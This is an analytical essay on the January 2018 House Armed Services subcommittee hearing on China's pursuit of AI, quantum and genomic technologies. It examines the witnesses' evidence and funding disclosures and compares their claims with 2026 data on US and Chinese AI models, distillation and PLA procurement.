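# The January 2018 House Armed Services hearing on China's pursuit of emerging technologies

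## What the hearing was and who took part

On Tuesday, 9 January 2018, the US House Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities questioned three policy experts about China's progress in artificial intelligence, quantum technology, genomics and related fields. The subcommittee oversaw defense science and technology. It met in open session in room 2118 of the Rayburn House Office Building, from 2:00 to 3:40 p.m. The official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019, H.A.S.C. No. 115-63), contains the full transcript and all three written statements. Nobody submitted other documents for the record, and no member sent the witnesses questions afterwards.

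A subcommittee hearing gathers information for members of Congress and helps them oversee the executive branch, but it cannot make law. Its most direct way to influence a statute is through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The chairwoman closed by saying that work on the NDAA would take up the topic again. The subcommittee's role in that work was limited because the full committee kept export controls, technology transfer and acquisition policy for itself, under the rules printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2018). Members and witnesses spent a good part of the 100 minutes on those subjects.

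The format also does little to test evidence. Witnesses file a written statement 48 hours ahead and summarize it aloud. Each member then gets five minutes for both questions and answers. The chair may put witnesses under oath, but the transcript shows no oath that day. No opposing expert was there to object, so an unreliable figure could enter the record unchallenged. One member asked whether a spending comparison was like for like, but that was an exception.

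### The members and the witnesses

Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, presided. *Tighten Monitoring Of Chinese Investments, Experts Tell HASC* (Clark, 2018), a report for the trade outlet Breaking Defense, called her the subcommittee's new chairwoman. James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Nine of the subcommittee's 17 members spoke. A tenth questioner, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat with a Silicon Valley district, came as a guest because he belonged to the full committee but not to the subcommittee. Committee rules allow such guests to ask questions after the subcommittee's members have had their turn, but not to vote.

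Dean Cheng, the first witness, was a senior research fellow at the Heritage Foundation and the only one of the three who had spent a career on China. He had studied its defense industry for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, then worked for 13 years as an analyst at the contractor SAIC and at the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research institute. Cheng (2018) opened *China's S&T and Innovation Efforts* by saying that his views were his own, not Heritage's. Heritage stated that it took no money from any government. In 2016 about three quarters of its income came from individuals, a fifth from foundations and under 2 percent from corporations.

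Paul Scharre directed the technology and national security program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He was a former Army Ranger with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2008 to 2013 he worked on policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. His disclosure form is by far the fullest. Taiwan's representative office in the United States paid CNAS $640,000 from 2015 through 2017. Japan's government paid it a little under $690,000 in the same years for studies such as "Alliance Requirements for Managing China's Maritime Might". CNAS also held Pentagon contracts, including a $39,161 subcontract for a wargame about the Strategic Capabilities Office, one of the offices that Scharre urged Congress to build on.

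William Carter was deputy director of the technology policy program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He had previously worked at Goldman Sachs, a New York hedge fund and the Council on Foreign Relations, and had taken part in unofficial dialogues on cyber policy with China and Russia. CSIS reported receiving about $825,000 from the Defense Department in 2015 for a study of the Pacific Command's region and about $284,000 from the State Department for a workshop on cyber issues. It also listed $20,000 from Japan's trade promotion body in 2017.

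Readers of the testimony should know that Taiwan and Japan, which both have a direct stake in how Washington sees China, helped fund one witness's institution, though this does not show that any donor influenced the testimony. The disclosure form also has gaps. It covers only US and foreign government money related to the subject of the hearing, so it omits company donations, and a witness who testifies as an individual, as Cheng did, need not report the institution's contracts. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed such forms from three House committees, including Armed Services. Its *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* concluded that the rule does not require witnesses to disclose every potential foreign conflict of interest.

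All three witnesses came from Washington think tanks. No Pentagon or intelligence officials, technology company representatives or university China specialists testified, which left gaps in the panel's expertise. When Langevin asked about Chinese work on railguns and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, Scharre answered that he did not have many details. None of the witnesses built AI systems for a living, which would have helped them judge how good China's were.

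### Beijing and Washington in early 2018

The document behind much of the discussion was not quite six months old. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English text on 1 August. As DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders it, the plan has three stages:

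| Target year | Aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced levels | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

Stefanik described the 2030 goal as "dominance", which is stronger than the Chinese wording. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan said that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top AI researchers to meet demand. It combined state planning with a "market-dominant" principle, under which companies choose their own technical path and the government guides, supports and regulates. It also called for civilian and military researchers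 to share results with each other.

Chinese AI predates the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out the month after the hearing that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The government was catching up with them. Its next step was a three-year action plan for the AI industry, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued on 12 December 2017, four weeks before the hearing. No one at the hearing mentioned the action plan, which is available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*.

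The Pentagon was reorganizing at the same time. Congress had recently re-established the post of Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to put one official in charge of the department's technology effort, and the nominee, Mike Griffin, was awaiting confirmation. Two smaller efforts were already running: Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office for buying from commercial technology firms without the usual slow contracting, and Project Maven, which Stefanik called the Algorithmic Warfare Working Group. Maven was a team working to bring commercial machine learning into military use, at first to sift drone video. Scharre described it as an attempt to break down barriers between the Pentagon and companies that do not normally build weapons.

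Neither the members nor the witnesses defined the phrase "emerging and exponential" technology. Stefanik came closest less than three weeks later, in an article for The Washington Times (2018). She listed AI, high-performance and quantum computing, and genomic engineering as the newer technologies that the hearing had covered, and separated them from hypersonic missiles and directed energy, weapons that the subcommittee had studied before. "Exponential" presumably refers to steady doubling. Scharre's written statement gives the examples of computer chips, whose performance doubled about every two years, and the cost of reading a human genome, which fell even faster.

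The witnesses chose for themselves which technologies to cover. Cheng added drones and a Moon lander. Carter (2018), in *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security*, dropped "exponential" from his title and added cyber operations, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons. The scope matters when judging the testimony because "China is ahead" could be true of one technology and false of another.

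### Two opening statements

In her opening statement, Stefanik described China's plans as a "top-down government-driven agenda" that tied industry, universities and civil society together. She warned that planning, money and patience might let China overtake the United States in many fields, and she also spoke of market barriers that favored Chinese firms and of China's growing hold on data. But she called Chinese dominance "not a foregone conclusion". She also criticized Congress, saying that China's leaders seemed to understand that technology drives economic growth and that Congress might need to relearn this amid its fights over automatic budget cuts and stopgap funding. She wanted the new under secretary to be the "prime mover" of change in the Pentagon and to turn DIUx, Maven and similar experiments into more than "one-off quick gains".

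Langevin was also alarmed, saying that other countries' advances endangered American technological superiority and in some cases had already eliminated it. But he disagreed with Stefanik about how to respond. He wanted a strategy that built up American strength in general, "as opposed to a strategy that simply attempts to counter one country's activities", and he asked that the United States keep collaborating and sharing to avoid alienating scientists abroad. He returned to the point in the second round of questions.

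The two members differed more in emphasis than by party, and neither challenged the other on the point. But a strategy against one country leads to screening that country's investors and guarding technology from them, while a strategy of general strength leads to research money, schools and visas. The second also gives some reason to welcome Chinese students, whom the first would treat as a risk. The witnesses' advice later in the afternoon supported both approaches.

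### What the members asked

Each member came with a particular worry:

- **Stefanik:** how an open society competes with national plans, and who controls data, genetic data included.
- **Langevin:** who will build the first useful quantum computer, and who will write the international rules for new technologies.
- **Ralph Abraham (Louisiana):** Chinese ownership of American firms, and the misuse of gene editing.
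- **Rick Larsen (Washington):** how to write an investment law that does not chase the latest technology, and whether the Pentagon still pictures its industrial base as steel and airplanes.
- **Austin Scott (Georgia):** slow procurement, and the military's dependence on satellites.
- **Beto O'Rourke (Texas):** whether hostility to immigrants drives talent away.
- **Brad Wenstrup (Ohio):** whether too many agencies share the review of foreign investment.
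- **Jackie Speier (California):** empty science posts at the White House, and foreign hackers and software.
- **Doug Lamborn (Colorado):** subsidized Chinese satellites.
- **Khanna:** federal spending on AI, and a possible AI center inside the Pentagon.

Lamborn said that Chinese factories had built 40 satellites in two years and that Beijing was undercutting American makers, for instance by subsidizing launches. The previous year's NDAA included a ban he had written on Pentagon purchases of satellite communications that rely on Chinese hardware. Cheng agreed about subsidies, but only in the sense that a state-owned company backed by a state-run bank is subsidized "almost by definition", and he gave no figures. He said China was selling satellites packaged with ground stations to newcomers such as Nigeria, Bolivia and Venezuela at prices nobody else could match. He thought it would probably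 move on to large constellations of small satellites and to selling the data they collect.

Lamborn then asked whether this raised the price of the Pentagon's own satellites. Cheng doubted it, since he knew of no foreign competition for those contracts and American arms export rules already held China back, but he said there could be indirect effects through parts such as solar panels and batteries. Carter was more optimistic, saying that American space companies knew they could not compete on price with existing technology, which was pushing them to innovate. Lamborn got agreement that China's prices were a commercial threat, but little support for the idea that they were hurting defense procurement.

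Speier began with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had gone a year without a director. Scharre and Carter both thought the vacancy was harmful because nobody senior was there to act on the work that lower-level staff were still doing. In one of the few flat disagreements of the day, Cheng said he would rather leave the post empty than have a director like one under the previous administration, who he said had promoted space cooperation with China.

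She then turned to two security failures. Hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the files of federal employees, and by her account China had access to them for a year before the government noticed. Federal agencies had also bought security software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, until the government decided that it could not be trusted. The NDAA for 2018, which was already law, barred the whole US government from using Kaspersky's products. Speier asked whether there were other Kasperskys, from China or elsewhere. "Absolutely, yes," said Cheng, who named the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo but described no specific compromise by either. Scharre blamed computer systems designed to put efficiency ahead of security, and suggested making companies pay when they lose personal data. Carter said that cybersecurity specialists had known about Kaspersky's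 ties to the Russian state for years, and that the problem was "getting the right people to listen to the right people".

Abraham, a physician, warned that a well-funded private group might use gene editing to do harm, the one danger raised that had little to do with China. Scharre recommended spending on defenses because techniques that consist of information are very hard to contain. Cheng wanted punishment to be swift and certain enough to deter a second attack, even if it failed to deter the first. Carter hoped that scientists' ethics would help in the short term, but he did not sound sure that they would be enough.

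Reporters emphasized different parts of the hearing. Clark led with the need to watch Chinese investments. All three witnesses favored this but disagreed about how far the government should go. Air & Space Forces Magazine led with the call for a US strategy to meet China's rise and gave Carter the most coverage. An article that CNAS (2018) excerpted the next day concentrated on President Trump's rhetoric about immigrants and the White House's lack of focus on technology.

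## How far China had come: the evidence the witnesses gave

All three witnesses told the subcommittee that China was close to the United States in several technologies and perhaps ahead in some. As evidence, they cited counts of papers, contest wins, government pledges and descriptions of machines, often in the same paragraph. A count of papers shows how much research a country does, while citations and contest results are a better guide to the quality of that research. Pledges show what officials hope to spend. None of these establishes whether a country can build something that works, which is presumably what an armed services committee most needs to know.

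### Artificial intelligence in 2018

Scharre ranked China "second only to the United States" in AI, while Carter called the competition "neck and neck", and no member asked about the difference. The two assessments were less independent than they looked, because both men relied on the same report, *Battlefield Singularity*, which Elsa Kania had published at Scharre's think tank two months earlier.

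Scharre's main figure was that China had published more papers than the United States on deep learning every year since 2014. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, trains large networks of simple computing units on millions of examples. Scharre took the figure from a US government research plan of October 2016, so the data were more than a year old. In his written statement, he added that China also led in "cited publications". This seems to count papers that have been cited at least once, so it still measures volume. Carter wrote that China published the most AI papers but that American papers were more widely cited. The two claims can both be true, since Carter was comparing how much attention the papers get, and he was describing AI as a whole.

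The other measures were mixed:

- **Conference papers.** The 2017 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence accepted roughly as many papers from China as from the United States. Reviewers choose these papers, so this is better evidence of quality than a raw count, but it is only one conference.
- **Contests.** Chinese teams "dominated" ImageNet, a contest in recognizing what is in photographs, for two years. A Chinese start-up, Yitu, won a face recognition challenge run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Scharre's source for Yitu's win was a press release whose headline claims first place in "identification accuracy", which may be narrower than winning the whole challenge.
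- **Patents.** The United States still held more AI patents, though China's number was growing faster.

Carter cited news stories about Chinese voice assistants, a translation gadget, image recognition and road tests of Baidu's self-driving cars. Unlike counts of papers, these stories show that Chinese companies were building working products. But news of a product launch is weak evidence about who is ahead, and the image recognition story dated from May 2015.

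Near the end of the hearing, Speier said that the geneticist Francis Collins had visited a former shoe factory in China where 3,000 people were working on the genome, and she asked whether China had eclipsed the United States. Carter said that headcount was the wrong measure. In synthetic biology, AI and quantum research, he said, a tiny elite was far ahead even of other very good scientists, and he thought the best people in many of these fields were still at US institutions. Scharre had likewise written that Chinese AI researchers were less experienced than American ones, but improving.

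This evidence fits Scharre's ranking better than Carter's phrase. China led in volume and did very well in contests, but it trailed in citations, patents and, by Carter's own account, top researchers.

### The distance between AI models in 2026

The witnesses had no common way to measure AI systems. Researchers now give Chinese and American models the same tests and calculate how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

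The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average covers models up to December 2025. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It found an average gap of four months and 8 points, about the difference in score between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This comparison is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, but it is useful because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

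In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far open-weight models lagged on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index built for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so the result depends a good deal on the date chosen. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which puts China about three months ahead of the United States in that category. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

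The choice of index matters too. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a score of 55 on 23 October. Three American models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, at 58. On that index, the race looked very close that week. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026), put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. It also showed the United States ahead in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and China ahead in publications, which is much the same split as in 2018.

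There are two reasons to think that such indexes overstate the Chinese models' abilities. First, developers can tune a model to tests that they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests written after January 2025, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Second, an average can hide a large weakness. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind at its release. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined its cyberattack abilities, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2 percent, against an average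 of 76.2 percent for top US models.

Scharre's description of China as "second only to the United States" still holds almost nine years later, with China months behind. Calling the two countries "neck and neck" was premature in 2018. In 2026 it is defensible on some indexes in some weeks, but not for cyberattack skills.

### Money

Carter said in his written statement that two Chinese cities, Xiangtan and Tianjin, had pledged a total of $7 billion to AI projects, while the whole US government spent $1.1 billion on AI research and development in 2015. Langevin found this confusing and asked whether the figures were comparable. Carter replied that the comparison was "not strictly apples to apples".

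The $7 billion that two Chinese cities promised for AI is not directly comparable to the $1.1 billion estimate of Washington's actual investment. The American figure covered one year, whereas Carter gave no period for the Chinese one. Spread over five years, $7 billion comes to $1.4 billion a year, but over ten years it comes to $700 million, which is less than the American figure. City support for an industry can also pay for much besides research, such as buildings or stakes in companies. The comparison shows that Chinese local governments were eager to back AI, but not that the two cities were outspending Washington on research.

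Carter also wrote that the pledges came after the national AI plan of July 2017. His sources were two New York Times articles, one from May 2017 and the other from 20 July, the day China released the plan. The cities were therefore almost certainly not responding to it.

Carter's answer to Langevin was more balanced than the statistic. He said that American companies were investing huge amounts, that American investors were more experienced, and that much of the Chinese money was going into companies and technologies that might never produce results. But he also said that the US government was putting in "essentially no money", which is hard to reconcile with his own figure of $1.1 billion. The House Armed Services Committee's transcript attributes that figure to a report by the "National Security Investment Consultant Institute", almost certainly a mishearing of "NSTC". Carter's footnote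 cites an October 2016 report by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body.

Khanna cited a much larger number, saying he had read in the testimony about China "proposing almost $150 billion in the next 5 years of funding" for AI. None of the three printed statements contains this figure. The most likely source is the Chinese plan's target of a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030. At the mid-2017 exchange rate, 1 trillion yuan was just under $150 billion. If so, Khanna mistook the industry's target size for a government budget and placed it several years too early. The closest figure in the statements is Cheng's report that the Chinese company Alibaba would invest $15 billion in research over three years. Carter and Scharre both answered Khanna's question without correcting his number.

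Carter had a better case on computer chips, since he could point to money already spent. A national fund had provided over $20 billion to the Chinese chip industry, and 2017 was the first year in which designing chips brought in more revenue than the simpler work of packaging and testing them. He added that the industry's revenue grew by almost 20 percent in 2017, compared with 3.4 percent in the rest of the world. But the November 2017 press release he cited gives 19.86 percent in its headline as a forecast for 2018, so he may have put the forecast in the wrong year. Revenue growth also doesn't show that Chinese chips are as good as foreign ones.

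### Quantum technology and supercomputers

Carter said that China "may already be ahead" in quantum technology, and wrote "well ahead" in his written statement. Quantum technology includes quantum communication, which uses single particles of light to share secret keys, and quantum computing, which uses the same physics to calculate. A country can be good at one and poor at the other, so much depends on which he meant.

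The strongest evidence of China's progress was in quantum communication. In August 2016 China launched the Micius satellite, which sends particles of light to stations on the ground. Measuring such a particle disturbs it, so an eavesdropper leaves traces. This lets two parties agree on a key that they have good reason to think nobody has copied, and use it to encrypt an ordinary message. According to Cheng, China used the satellite to send data over 1,200 kilometers in August 2017, and a month later to supply the keys for a video call between Beijing and Vienna. His written statement wrongly calls Micius "the first quantum computer on a satellite", but in his spoken remarks he called it a communication satellite, which it is.

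In computing, Scharre cited a Chinese processor with ten qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so ten qubits take 1,024, which any laptop can handle. Getting ten qubits to work together was a real laboratory result, but breaking codes would take thousands of error-corrected qubits. The other evidence on Chinese quantum computing was mostly about funding, including a planned $10 billion national laboratory.

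The witnesses also had little evidence about the American position to compare with China's. Carter called that position "murky" because much of the research was secret, and he relied on American researchers who said they were falling behind for lack of funds. They may well be right, but they stood to gain from more funding. Scharre was more careful, telling Langevin that it was difficult to assess from open sources who would build the first quantum computer.

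Carter also mentioned Chinese claims to have tested a quantum radar that could detect stealth aircraft. Such a radar would send out one of a pair of linked particles, keep the other, and use the link to pick out a faint echo from the noise. He warned that some of China's announced advances were "likely embellished". He limited this warning to quantum technology in his written statement but extended it to AI at the hearing.

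O'Rourke, who admitted that he barely understood why quantum technology mattered, asked for the big picture. Scharre answered that a quantum computer could in principle "crack all known cryptography", though building a practical one would be very hard. The claim about cryptography is too broad. A large quantum computer would break most of the public-key cryptography then in use, which lets strangers agree on a key or check a signature over the internet, because it could quickly factor big numbers and solve some related problems. It would do much less damage to ciphers whose users already share a secret key. The best known quantum method cuts a search through 2ⁿ keys to about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, so doubling the key length restores the lost security. Mathematicians have also designed public-key methods that no known quantum attack breaks, and the United States has since adopted standards of this kind.

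However, Scharre was right about stored messages. A spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a suitable machine exists. A message that has to stay secret for 25 years is already at risk if the machine is built in 20, whatever its sender does later.

In 2018 Langevin asked whether the United States or China would get the "keys to the kingdom" by building a quantum computer. A threat to existing cryptography later came from AI models. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, but both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

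Supercomputers were Cheng's clearest example of Chinese leadership. The two fastest in the world, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2, were Chinese, and the fastest American machine ranked fifth. TaihuLight ran entirely on Chinese-made processors, so it is also good evidence of skill in chip design. But the ranking measures speed on one kind of numerical problem, and a high place in it is not evidence of skill in AI, though Abraham brought up Cheng's point about fast computers after describing AI as a computer that thinks for itself. Scharre explained in his statement that deep learning had advanced thanks to graphics chips and large amounts of data.

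### Genomics

Scharre told the subcommittee that BGI, a Chinese company formerly known as the Beijing Genomics Institute, was the world's largest genetic research center and "has sequenced the genomes of millions of Americans". This was the afternoon's most direct claim about ordinary Americans, and one of the most weakly supported. In the House Armed Services Committee's text of his statement, the sentence has no footnote of its own. The footnote to the next sentence, on BGI's ties to the Chinese government and to military research institutes, cites an unpublished manuscript by Kania. Depending on whether that footnote covers both sentences, the claim had either a source that no member could have checked or no source at all.

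The number is also hard to believe as stated. Reading a whole human genome cost roughly $1,000 in 2017, so even two million would have cost about $2 billion. Scharre may have meant genetic tests that read only parts of a genome, or samples rather than people, but he did not say so and nobody asked. Stefanik instead raised hacks of American health systems and China's ban on exporting genetic data about its own population. Scharre replied that the idea of giant databases of human genomes was "a little bit actually scary", which is a reasonable worry even if the "millions" are wrong.

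His other, more specific example was BGI's 2013 purchase of Complete Genomics, an American company, which gave BGI a newer generation of sequencing technology. The deal shows that China could buy a capability. Cheng cited Chinese research instead. Chinese scientists had run the first human trial of cells altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, in a patient with lung cancer, and had edited cloned human embryos with genetic diseases. Being first with a human trial takes scientific skill, but it can also reflect looser rules, and Cheng did not try to separate the two.

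### Was China still copying?

Cheng wanted Congress to give up the idea that China could only steal. China, he wrote, "is not reliant on stealing technology; it is increasingly an innovator". He accepted that espionage still lowered China's research costs, and argued only that its growing list of "firsts" should end the belief that it was "wholly dependent upon exploiting others' innovations".

TaihuLight and Micius belong on the list. DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the consumer drone market, probably does too, since a market leader has no competitor ahead of it to copy. But Cheng also counted a lander on the far side of the Moon, which by his own account China had not yet launched. It landed there in January 2019, a year after the hearing.

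China's progress is now harder to judge from its AI models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's maker Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

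The size of the gap cannot show whether Chinese companies mostly copied American models, because a capable company with fewer chips could also stay a few months behind the leader. Cheng's narrow claim holds either way. Distillation does not explain China's progress in processors or satellites, and a company still needs considerable skill to build a good model from another's outputs. The broader claim, that China now sets the pace, has less support in AI. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it could not easily explain a Chinese model that was clearly ahead of every American one. Epoch AI found no such model between 2023 and the end of 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the closest challenger in 2026, came second.

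## Why China's system was thought to give it a military advantage

The witnesses thought China could gain a military advantage without overtaking the United States in research. Scharre and Carter argued that China's armed forces could obtain commercial technology more easily, and that its huge population gave its AI developers more data. Carter added that China needed only enough technology to disable American forces.

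### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian organizations and the military. The argument that it gives China an edge has three steps:

1. Private companies now develop the technologies that will matter most in war, above all AI.
2. China's military can get these technologies from companies more easily than the Pentagon can.
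3. So if the two countries have equally good AI, China will get more military power out of it.

In the hearing record, Scharre supported the second step of the argument mostly with American failings, such as the "largely self-imposed barriers" between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. He said little about China except that its public and private sectors were closer than America's. Carter agreed that China had the advantage. Both men cited Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* on China's policy, but neither named a system that the PLA had obtained from a private company.

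Cheng made a broader claim about a "whole-of-society approach", which covers anything that companies, universities or citizens do to help China compete, whether or not the military benefits. The aim is "comprehensive national power", a Chinese term for a country's total strength, including its economy, armed forces, science, political unity and diplomatic standing. The military can therefore help companies as well as receive help from civilians. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking American nuclear, metals and solar organizations to benefit Chinese competitors. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, counts civilian volunteers among China's forces for network warfare. Purchasing records can be used to partly test claims about fusion, but the whole-of-society approach is much harder to test because almost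 anything a Chinese organization does can count as evidence for it.

Cheng nevertheless expected top-down direction to lose in the long run. He compared the choice facing Congress with President Eisenhower's in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union ran its military industry from above and the United States relied more on private companies and tax incentives. But Eisenhower's administration also founded NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and by the end of the decade the federal government was paying for more than half of American research and development. Carter offered the space race as another exception, saying that the Soviets "lacked freedom and they innovated." Even if Cheng is right about which system invents more, a country that invents less could still get inventions to its army faster.

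Carter had his own objections. He wrote that central planning could waste resources and distort markets, and that China had based fusion on American programs. The programs he named were DIUx and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for US intelligence agencies. Chinese planners did study American practice, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 report by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). But President Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, eight years before the Pentagon created DIUx, so DIUx can only have influenced later versions. China's version could also grow larger than the American programs, which Carter himself called "tiny".

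McFaul and colleagues also provide the best available test of the second step. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two. Nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But the state-owned firms' contracts were more than four times as large on average, and totaled $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the companies that reported no state ownership.

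One of the newer companies, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone called the TB-001. The sale was among the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete military system. But Tengden had ties to the state, since its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it.

The speed of Chinese purchasing also fits Scharre's account. He had told the subcommittee that the Pentagon needed to think in "months instead of years". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products and found that many set a schedule of three to six months. Most of the requests had small budgets, however, and it found none for a major weapons system.

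The PLA has also asked for commercial models by name. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a range where personnel practice cyber operations, and that one from October 2024 called for GLM, Zhipu's family of models. This is weaker evidence of fusion than it looks, because both developers publish open-weight models that the PLA can use without their help. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

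A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents showed Chinese military researchers training Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The researchers needed no special relationship with either company to do this.

None of this research measures the Pentagon in the same way, so it cannot settle which military has easier access. In June 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which supports Scharre's view. But in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The PLA does buy AI from private companies, but McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy was the reason, and they found that newcomers still faced high barriers.

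### China's share of the world's data

Stefanik said that China was on track to have "roughly 30 percent of the world's data by 2030". Deep learning needs data, and Scharre wrote that China's 730 million internet users seemed more comfortable sharing theirs than Western users were. He explained that Chinese companies could use this data to learn about human behavior and build better AI.

Stefanik gave no source for the forecast at the hearing or in her article for The Washington Times. Carter gave the same figure, along with 20 percent by 2020, and cited Kania's report. Nobody at the hearing explained what counted as data or how it was measured. Axios (2019) reported that China's data was growing 3 percent faster than the global average. If that means 3 percent a year, a share of 20 percent in 2020 would reach about 27 percent in 2030. By this rough check, the forecast looks a little high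 but not absurd.

Carter doubted that China's share would matter much. He said American companies had "a huge advantage on the other 70" percent. Facebook alone had more than 2 billion users, compared with China's population of 1.4 billion, and its users were more varied than those of Chinese services. He worried that foreign privacy laws and rules requiring data to be stored locally would erode this lead.

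Nikkei Asia's *China rises as world's data superpower as internet fractures* put China's share of cross-border data flows at 23 percent and America's at 12 percent. Those figures measure traffic across borders, not which company holds the data or can train a model on it, so they do not necessarily undercut Carter.

Scharre's argument made good sense for the AI of 2018. Face recognition improves with training on more faces, and Probasco and colleagues count China among the leaders in it. But the large language models that have since dominated AI learn mainly from text and computer code, much of it on the public internet, where developers in any country can collect it. Chinese mobile payment records would teach such a model little about programming.

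Distillation has also given Chinese developers valuable training data from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way, and that American firms are helping to supply data for Chinese models. Cory (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, treated distillation as a new part of China's strategy for acquiring data. Distillation also appeals to the PLA because it produces small, specialized models that run without vast computing power (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026).

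If China's own data had been decisive, its developers would have had less reason to learn from American models and would probably not still be months behind. This evidence is indirect, and a large national share of data may still help with surveillance or genetics.

### Offset strategies and the fear of a first strike

An offset strategy uses new technology to cancel an opponent's advantage in conventional forces. Carter described three American ones:

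| Period | Technology |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Nuclear weapons, to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces |
| 1970s | Precision weapons, stealth, and satellites for surveillance and communications |
| From 2014 | AI and robotics, miniaturization, constant connectivity, quantum computing |

He argued that China was now running its own offset against the United States. He wrote that the earlier American offsets had succeeded because adversaries "didn't even know" they were in a race. That cannot be true of the first offset, since the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. His point about the present is stronger. China had published its plans and was investing in the same technologies as the Pentagon, so neither side could expect to surprise the other.

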